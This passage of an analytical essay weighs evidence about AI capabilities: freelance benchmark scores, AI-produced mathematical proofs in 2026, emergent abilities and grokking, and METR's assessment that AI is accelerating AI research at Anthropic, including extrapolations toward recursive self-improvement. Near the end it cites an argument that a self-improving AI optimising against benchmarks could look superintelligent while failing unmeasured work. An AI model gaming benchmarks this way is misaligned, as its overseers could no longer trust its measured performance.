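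Part of the rise comes from how the index counts success. A project that is almost good enough counts as a failure, so gradual improvement can appear as a late, sudden jump in the score. Some early failures were also due to corrupted or missing files, and fixing those would raise the score without making the model more general. But producing a file that opens is far from enough to satisfy a paying client, and a table of remembered answers couldn't replace 99 professionally acceptable projects.

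Someone who holds the heuristics view can explain the result only by adding to the view as Ruthenis stated it in March 2025. One possibility is that freelance work is much closer to the training data than it looks. Clients often want a floor plan, a logo or a short animation that resembles thousands of earlier ones, so a model could do well by adapting familiar solutions. If so, it should succeed mostly on the most conventional projects, and the quality of its work should drop sharply on unusual ones. Another possibility is that developers built practice environments for one trade after another. In that case, models should have improved most in the trades where companies spent the most, and very little in trades that nobody trained them for.

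The second explanation fits Patel's observations about the industry, but it makes the heuristics view a weaker reason to expect long timelines. It would mean that developers had covered a large part of remote freelance work in thirteen months, one job after another, as theahura suggested. The difference would show mainly in how much training later trades need. If developers are adding trades one at a time, each should need about as much training as the last, or more if the easy ones came first, whereas a model that had learned general procedures should need less for each new trade.

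Anyone who holds the general-procedures view has to explain why Fable 5.2 failed on 59 percent of projects, and a breakdown by trade and type of error would help. Failures spread across every trade, mostly from missed requirements or unchecked files, would look like unreliability. If the agent almost always succeeded in some trades and almost never in others that take people about as long, the results would look more like the clusters Ruthenis described. The testers could also alter the projects, for instance by asking for the same building on a triangular plot or the same animation in reverse order, and pay professionals to do the altered versions too. A professional could usually do the altered version for a little more money. If the agent's score fell far more than the professionals' did, its 41.3 percent would be a poor guide to how well it would handle a new client's request.

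## Whether models can produce new research

A research result has to be new, unlike a client's floor plan, which can resemble thousands of earlier ones. In February 2025, Cole Wyeth asked other LessWrong users whether language models had produced any novel insight. If models reason generally, a system that has read most of the published literature should sometimes connect facts that no single specialist knows. Within a few months, people were responding to such doubts by citing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had found new solutions to mathematical problems.

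The argument grew much bigger in autumn 2026. People on both sides often treat three claims as one: that models find new results, that they invent new methods, and that they choose worthwhile questions in fields where checking an answer is slow. Forecasts that AI will take over research depend on all three, but most of the evidence is about new results.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions a computer can score. People set up the problem and the scoring program, and the system then repeats a cycle that imitates evolution. A language model reads programs that have scored well and proposes changes to their code. The scoring program tests each new version, and the system keeps the good ones and discards the rest.

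Automatic scoring lets an unreliable model achieve a great deal. Suppose a better solution needs 20 separate improvements, and the model finds the next one in one proposal out of 1,000. A system that keeps each improvement needs about 20,000 proposals, compared with about 10^60 if a single proposal had to contain all 20. The model can therefore succeed without a general procedure for the problem, as long as its guesses are much better than random.

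AlphaEvolve found ways to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications than any previously known method, and better ways to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon. It also made some of the low-level programs that Google uses to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Running 23 percent faster saves about 19 percent of a program's running time, so these programs must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that speeding them up could ever save. Improvements like this would speed up AI research a lot only if AlphaEvolve could find them for many different bottlenecks.

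One sceptic replied that these gains came from working through algebra that nobody had got round to, and expected many more of them without any sign of general intelligence. They said it would be more surprising if mathematicians began to take concepts directly from models' reasoning and build further theory on them. AlphaEvolve's results didn't meet this test of new methods.

### Research in invented domains

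AlphaEvolve's scoring program does all the testing, but a scientist also has to decide which test to run. In January 2025, eggsyntax and ncase published a small pilot experiment called Numberwang, in which models had to form and test hypotheses to work out a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers.

Suppose a model knows that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule and guesses that each number must be two more than the last. Testing 10, 12, 14 teaches it little, because that list would also fit if the numbers only had to increase. Testing 1, 2, 7 would distinguish the two hypotheses. Since the experimenters invent the rules, a model can't simply remember the answer.

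A larger experiment followed and contributed to eggsyntax's later confidence in language models, but *General Reasoning in LLMs* lists the experiment's full results as forthcoming. Without success rates or a comparison with people, the experiment is only modest evidence, and the results in real mathematics soon became much more important.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers by an internal model. Accounts of the number differ mainly because they count different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats each group as one open problem.

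| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Problems the papers address | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 (63% of 372) |
| Problems solved in special cases | about 100 (27% of 372) |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. People provided the list of problems and the mathematics that the proofs build on, but they did little to guide most of the work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used as much as a successful one, the total computation was closer to 32 hours per result, which is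 still very little for an open problem.

About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retracting by November 20, but none with Lean proofs had.

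Even a valid Lean proof can prove the wrong statement. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof that every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes, but this wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is about all even numbers from 4 upwards. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 Lean files in OpenAI's release didn't state the theorem in the paper they accompanied. Somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with the paper's, though this is much easier than checking a long proof.

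Novaknown also explains why many people doubted earlier announcements. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it isn't new research. Models are much less likely to have found existing proofs for the famous problems they solved in autumn 2026, because specialists had followed those problems closely for decades.

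### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard prediction by at most about √x, ignoring smaller factors. For x equal to a trillion, that is about a million. OpenAI's October release had included a proof of a weaker version that allows a difference of about x^(7/8), or 32 billion for the same x.

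On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of his account of who did what. Alpöge says they had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. He guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem, but says that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

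Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov about a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point (for instance, (x − 2)^3 is zero three times at 2). You can find multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the pair looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. They considered applying many lifts in a row, and Claude suggested using √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

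The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

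People understood the argument much more slowly. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records checks of both versions. Michael Rubinstein also used AI to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but its November 22 draft still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

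### A counterexample in five pages

The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether a transformation must map some smaller part of a space into itself. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a setting with lengths and angles that physicists use in quantum mechanics. The smaller part must be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its own sequences.

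On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives a transformation with no nontrivial invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The model can't simply have repeated an accepted answer, since earlier claimed proofs reached the opposite conclusion. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof that every such transformation has a nontrivial invariant subspace, then withdrew it after a gap came to light, and in 2023 another mathematician posted a paper with the same conclusion as theirs.

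Claude had help from another AI result. On November 5, while working on the problem, it read a construction from an October paper by OpenAI about an easier version. OpenAI built its transformation from blocks and separated them using projections that commute with the transformation, which means that applying the projection or the transformation first gives the same result. This method could not solve the full problem, because the transformation always maps the range of such a projection into itself. Claude adapted the idea by linking copies of the same block through small disturbances instead of separating the blocks with these projections.

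Matemáticas y sus fronteras lists small differences between the paper and the Lean proof, including a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the Lean theorem is about Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces, as it should be. The auditors ran the proof through three checkers. When they removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, the proof no longer worked.

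### Guidance, checkers and Deep Blue

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided it for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Nothing similar exists for medicine or business. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and had little effect on anything else.

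Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Until then, he argues, you could reasonably suspect that models were solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

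The invariant subspace result bears most directly on what Marcus says about guidance, because an internal model found the proof and the researchers' reported role came afterwards. Most of the October results also came from a single prompt. Guidance may still have been essential for the Riemann hypothesis, since a five-page counterexample probably needs much less planning than a proof of that size. But it's no longer plausible that models need an exceptional mathematician beside them to solve a famous problem. The ability evidently doesn't depend on one company or one collaborator either. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the long-standing conjecture that calculating a quantity called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating the similar-looking determinant.

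The comparison with Deep Blue also looks weaker than it did when Marcus made it. He took the proof's 250,000 pages as a sign that it was inelegant, but Sernau and colleagues published the short version three days later, so most of that length was unnecessary. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and do freelance projects.

Marcus's point about checkers still holds, because the invariant subspace proof also used Lean and Mathlib. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that these methods work best where you can test the answer. They disagree about how much important work can be tested this way, and AI research is the case that matters most for forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, argues that AI research has a lot in common with mathematics, and that the best systems may be able to start a cycle of self-improvement within months. Some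 AI research can clearly be tested, such as making a program run faster. But checking whether a new training method works in the largest models can take an expensive training run, and in METR's tests models were much less impressive at judging and designing research.

Häggström also discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people expected, as forecasts of a proof around 2035 might imply. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. His reply is a good reason to consider earlier dates, but it isn't evidence that such algorithms are easy to find.

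### Whether the methods are new

A model could solve an old problem by applying familiar techniques with unusual persistence, but mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require more. In March 2026, Terence Tao said they were fairly sure it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's account describes something like a new connection, but he and Claude share the credit for it.

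The strongest evidence that a model invented a method by itself comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. On the night of the release, she texted her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a redundant way of writing information that makes errors detectable. She didn't recognise either of the usual codes in it, and she complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. This was her first impression, but few people are better placed to tell whether an idea in this area is new.

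Other results look less original. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although Leech and colleagues note that it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. A September AFP story in El Comercio, *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026), includes the opinion that an earlier OpenAI result showed no creative leap. People who hold the heuristics view can argue that the literature contains so many techniques that a great many theorems can be reached by combining them a few times.

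That explanation may be right about how models find proofs, but it weakens the view as a reason for long timelines. If problems that specialists failed to solve for decades count as close to the training data, being limited to such problems doesn't restrict models much in mathematics. The original forecasts look worse, because the October papers satisfy the test Wyeth set in February 2025, which required a correct and reasonably novel paper with a language model as the main contributor. Ruthenis had allowed that AI might solve mathematics, but wrote that the rest of his predictions might then be invalid.

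Methods from these papers have also been useful elsewhere. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a determinant, based on Stepanov's work, that OpenAI announced on October 6, and ends less than six weeks later. The invariant subspace proof adapted another of OpenAI's October constructions. These cases partly meet the sceptic's test of whether mathematicians would build on concepts from models. But in the best examples so far, an AI model used the concept, either alone or with a mathematician. If people working without AI adopt some of these ideas over the next few years, it will be easier to argue that models can invent concepts as well as write long proofs.

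### Who chose the questions

People had already decided that these problems mattered. They had discussed the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, written hundreds of papers about its consequences and offered a million-dollar prize for a proof. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems. Giving a model known problems does not test whether it could have proposed the hypothesis or recognised that it was worth so much effort.

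Models do make smaller choices within a proof. Someone looking for a counterexample has to decide which construction to adapt and when to abandon an approach, and often can't tell for days whether the choice was good. The invariant subspace result is therefore some evidence that a model can choose useful intermediate questions. But the theorem gives the model a fixed target and a clear test of success, which a researcher choosing what to study next doesn't have.

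This ability is hard to test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says that its evaluation couldn't measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures or generalises existing results. One approach would be to ask models and mathematicians for new conjectures, hide who wrote each one, and have specialists predict which will lead to further work. Their predictions could be wrong, so a convincing answer might take years.

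Moshkovitz described a possible future in which mathematics is wonderful for people with creative ideas, because AI can help check and carry them out. Research could then become much faster while still depending on people for direction. A forecaster who expects this future should predict large gains in productivity but be more doubtful that AI will run a whole research programme.

### Beyond mathematics

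Apart from AlphaEvolve's faster programs, the clearest results outside pure mathematics are in theoretical computer science, and these can be far from practical use. OpenAI's model found a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. For a signal of length n, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and the new one takes roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. On a billion data points, this would save less than one step in a trillion, all else being equal. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, but he expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas.

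A low success rate costs more in experimental sciences than in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's model produced a result for roughly one problem in eleven. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation, so researchers can easily afford ten failures for every success. If a model proposed drugs with the same success rate, and each needed a three-year, $20 million trial, finding one that worked would cost about $220 million on average. Even if the trials ran at the same time, they would take three years. For a model to be as useful in medicine as in mathematics, it would need to be right far more often, or researchers would need a much cheaper way to find its mistakes.

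## Whether gains come gradually or abruptly

How soon models could become that reliable depends partly on whether their abilities improve gradually or abruptly. "Abrupt" can refer to three different kinds of change. A model may suddenly acquire one skill, such as adding three-digit numbers. A new model may be much better than its predecessors at nearly everything. Or progress may speed up and stay faster, even if no single model stands out. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others, since a network can suddenly learn to add while AI as a whole improves at its usual pace.

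### Emergent abilities and how people score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion scored much higher. LaMDA, a Google model, showed a similar jump at 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

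Some failures that seemed to require a new design disappeared in larger models. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that a different architecture or training objective might help. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

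In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, steady gains on each step produce a much steeper rise in the score.

| Accuracy on each step | Problems with all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
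| 0.99 | 90% |

Any pass mark can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that rises by the same amount each time a model grows by the same factor, while the result on a benchmark that reports only whether the model passed jumps from 0 to 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how apparent jumps turned into smooth curves when Schaeffer and his co-authors replaced accuracy with measures such as the probability of each correct token.

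Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six of their tasks, small models' loss improved while scores stayed near chance. But they argued that a lack of partial credit couldn't be the whole explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

A jump in performance that comes from how answers are scored can still matter to users. If a bank transfer has nine of the account number's ten digits right, the money goes to the wrong account, so the bank needs to know how often the whole number is right.

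### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some jumps remain whichever measure researchers use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the right option, and by a measure of error that changes smoothly with those probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after a model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

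*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained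 when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of exact accuracy.

As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded grew fairly steadily. Someone who trains only one network of each size could easily miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of small networks, 50 percent of medium ones and 80 percent of large ones learn to add long numbers. If the networks that learn score 90 percent and the rest score zero, the average score rises smoothly from 18 to 45 to 72 percent. But a developer with one network of each size might see scores of 0, 0 and 90 percent.

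Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold at a smaller size. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, even though they made no errors on the lengths they were trained on. Success became possible at a certain size, but likely only at a much larger one. This is good evidence that the same data and design can produce either a procedure that works on longer inputs or one that doesn't. It also means that one failed training run is weak evidence about what larger models can learn.

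The researchers saw a similar split on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They made 80 copies of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset each copy's final layers to random values and trained it further. With a certain mix of training data, some copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at or above chance. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around chance or better. A jump in exam scores can therefore come from learning something as minor as how to mark an answer.

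*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the inner workings of Pythia, an open language model, as it learned tasks, using ten training runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned this, but some smaller ones never did. When a network did learn it, the probability it gave to the right answer rose sharply between two saved copies, typically less than 1 percent of the training run apart.

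The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention patterns. The researchers inserted the patterns of 16 attention heads from just after the jump into the network from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier network already had nearly everything else required for it.

Copying from an earlier occurrence is a simple general procedure, so the result fits the expectation that networks learn such procedures abruptly. But a narrow rule may also depend on attending to exactly the right words, and a network could learn such a rule just as suddenly, so the abruptness doesn't show which kind of method the network has learned.

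### Small jumps inside a smooth curve

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain how a network's overall loss could fall smoothly even if it learns skills abruptly. The theory assumes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some are useful almost everywhere in the training text, while others matter only in rare passages. Under the theory, networks learn the most useful ones first.

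Number the skills in order of usefulness, and suppose that the share of text needing skill k is proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Suppose also that each skill lowers the error by the same amount wherever the text needs it. After a model has learned the first n skills, the error it could still remove is the total for all the others, which is roughly proportional to

1/n^a

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, this gives the A/N^a term in the scaling law.

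With a = 1, a model that has learned 10 skills has about 5.8 percent of the avoidable error left, compared with about 0.6 percent after 100 skills and about 0.06 percent after 1,000. Learning the 101st skill removes about 1 percent of the remaining error. The loss curve would barely move, although the model might go from always failing to always succeeding on text that requires that skill.

Baherwani and colleagues saw something like this on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each depending on a different set of three inputs. The network's total error fell in steps, one each time it learned which inputs mattered for an output. These steps are visible with only 16 outputs, but they should blend into a smooth curve when there are many thousands of skills that vary widely in usefulness. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly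 and almost at once.

The quantization model is equally compatible with heuristics and algorithms, since a single quantum could be a rule that makes an answer end in 4 or the whole procedure for carrying. It also explains why the loss curve is so little help in predicting when a model will learn a rare but valuable skill, such as noticing a certain kind of flaw in an experiment.

### How a network groks addition

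Grokking is the clearest case of a network moving from memorised answers to an algorithm. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how this happened in a tiny transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on about 30 percent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers.

During roughly the first 1,400 passes through these pairs, the network memorised the answers. It got nearly all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, so a tester at this point would have seen only a lookup table.

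The general circuit then grew for about 8,000 passes while the score on unseen sums stayed low. This circuit placed each number on several dials and added by rotating them, much like the method Kantamneni and Tegmark later described in larger language models. The network kept changing despite its near-perfect training score because the training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than a method that works for every pair, so weight decay favoured the general method.

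Over the next few thousand passes, the network removed the memorised answers, and its score on unseen sums rose rapidly to nearly 100 percent. An example with invented numbers shows why removing them could matter so much. Suppose that on an unseen sum the general circuit adds 2 points to the right answer, while leftovers from memorisation add 5 points to a wrong one. The network answers wrongly, and still does when the circuit adds 4 points. Once the circuit adds 5 and the leftovers only 3, the network's answer switches abruptly to the right one, even though both quantities changed gradually.

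Nanda and colleagues saw the circuit growing before the score rose by measuring how well the network did when they kept only the part of its output that came from the dials. A similar measure for a useful ability could give forecasters early warning of a jump. But the researchers could build theirs only after working out the algorithm, and nobody knows in advance what the algorithm for designing a good experiment would look like.

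It's less clear how much grokking happens in large language models. The tiny network saw the same few thousand sums thousands of times. A language model usually sees most of its training text only a few times, so it may never go through a long period when it has memorised its training data but can't generalise. It could still grok different skills at different times, but these changes wouldn't be visible in its average loss. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for the shift from memorisation to generalisation during language model pretraining, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) connects this shift to the relative speeds at which a network memorises and generalises.

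Some people have suggested in online discussions that a model can reason generally about a problem only if it has grokked that problem. If so, models would learn general procedures only for small, simple problems that are common in the training data, because grokking takes so much repetition. But grokking may be only one of several ways to learn a procedure. Xu and colleagues' transformer learned to execute arbitrary programs from examples that showed every step, so it had much less to discover.

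### Jumps in general ability

A model that learns to add doesn't become better at law, so a jump in general ability would require many scores to rise together at a single release, including scores in subjects that the developers had neglected. This could happen if a model acquired a procedure that almost every task uses. For example, a model that learned to catch half its own mistakes could complete tasks about twice as long in every subject where it could spot them.

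A new training method can also raise many scores, although the faster progress may be temporary. Suppose a company spends 1 percent of its training computation on reinforcement learning and multiplies that share by ten each year. After two years the share is 100 percent, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total training computation. *METR Time Horizons* used this kind of reasoning to predict that progress would slow again. If so, a forecaster could mistake a few years of faster progress for a permanent change.

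A new approach could have a larger effect. Ruthenis, for instance, expects slow gains from current methods and then a breakthrough that leads quickly to AGI. The heuristics view explains why current methods might fall short, but expecting a sudden advance afterwards depends on separate beliefs about how few ideas are missing and how much computing power is already available to exploit them.

A single jump can be hard to tell from a lasting change of pace. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year. A new model might add 15 points at once, with the old pace continuing afterward, or the pace might double to 30 points a year. After one year, the index is 30 points higher in both cases. After three years, it is 60 points higher in the first case and 90 in the second.

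This problem arose with Claude Mythos, a family of Anthropic models larger than its earlier ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that scores for public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but argues that scores for unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the same graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

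### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The graph comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining its data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

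The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
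| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Scores on the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

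METR was more confident in its finding that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration than in its estimate that AI caused 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted information that it said was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed the redactions and that one of its team members had declined a job offer from the company. The report is therefore good evidence that well-informed outsiders believe progress has sped up a lot, but weaker evidence for the exact figure.

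The report also doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become general researchers. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although staff described "signs of life". A model that relies on a large stock of heuristics could speed up researchers a great deal by writing code and running experiments quickly, as long as people chose the experiments.

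Even so, the estimate surprised many forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2 that would remain without AI's share of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

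### Cotra's extrapolation

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this cycle may already be much stronger than a doubled pace suggests. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computation still contributing one, would require three units from methods, or three times the old rate. If methods had instead contributed two units and computation one, methods would have to go from two units to five, or 2.5 times the old rate. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow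 for uncertainty.

Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment computation)

If computation for experiments stays on its previous trend, increasing the rate two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they had ten working days for every day that passes. Staff at the company informally report a factor of about twelve.

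These steps magnify any error in the starting figure. With the equal split between computation and methods, an overall speedup of 1.3 times implies that labour became about 2.6 times as effective, while a speedup of 3 times implies a factor of 25. Both speedups are within the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it. Self-reports give some support to a high figure, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

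Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first advance takes twelve months and each advance makes research 50 percent faster. If each advance takes 30 percent more work than the last, the next two take about 10.4 and 9 months. If each takes 70 percent more work, the next two take about 13.6 and 15.4 months, even though AI is still helping just as much.

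Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on its own. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computation for experiments would stop any large speedup. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger models than a company can afford to train.

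### Practice outside the data centre

Another objection is that even if AI automates AI research, expertise in everything else wouldn't quickly follow. Reed (2026) made this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* in May, six months before METR's report. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to look more and more like a superintelligence while failing at work the benchmarks don't measure.

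The argument starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Software suits them because the text of a program is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Much has been written about negotiation, for example, but no archive of negotiations is comparable to the public archives of code. Reed argues that a more efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because the data it would need doesn't exist.

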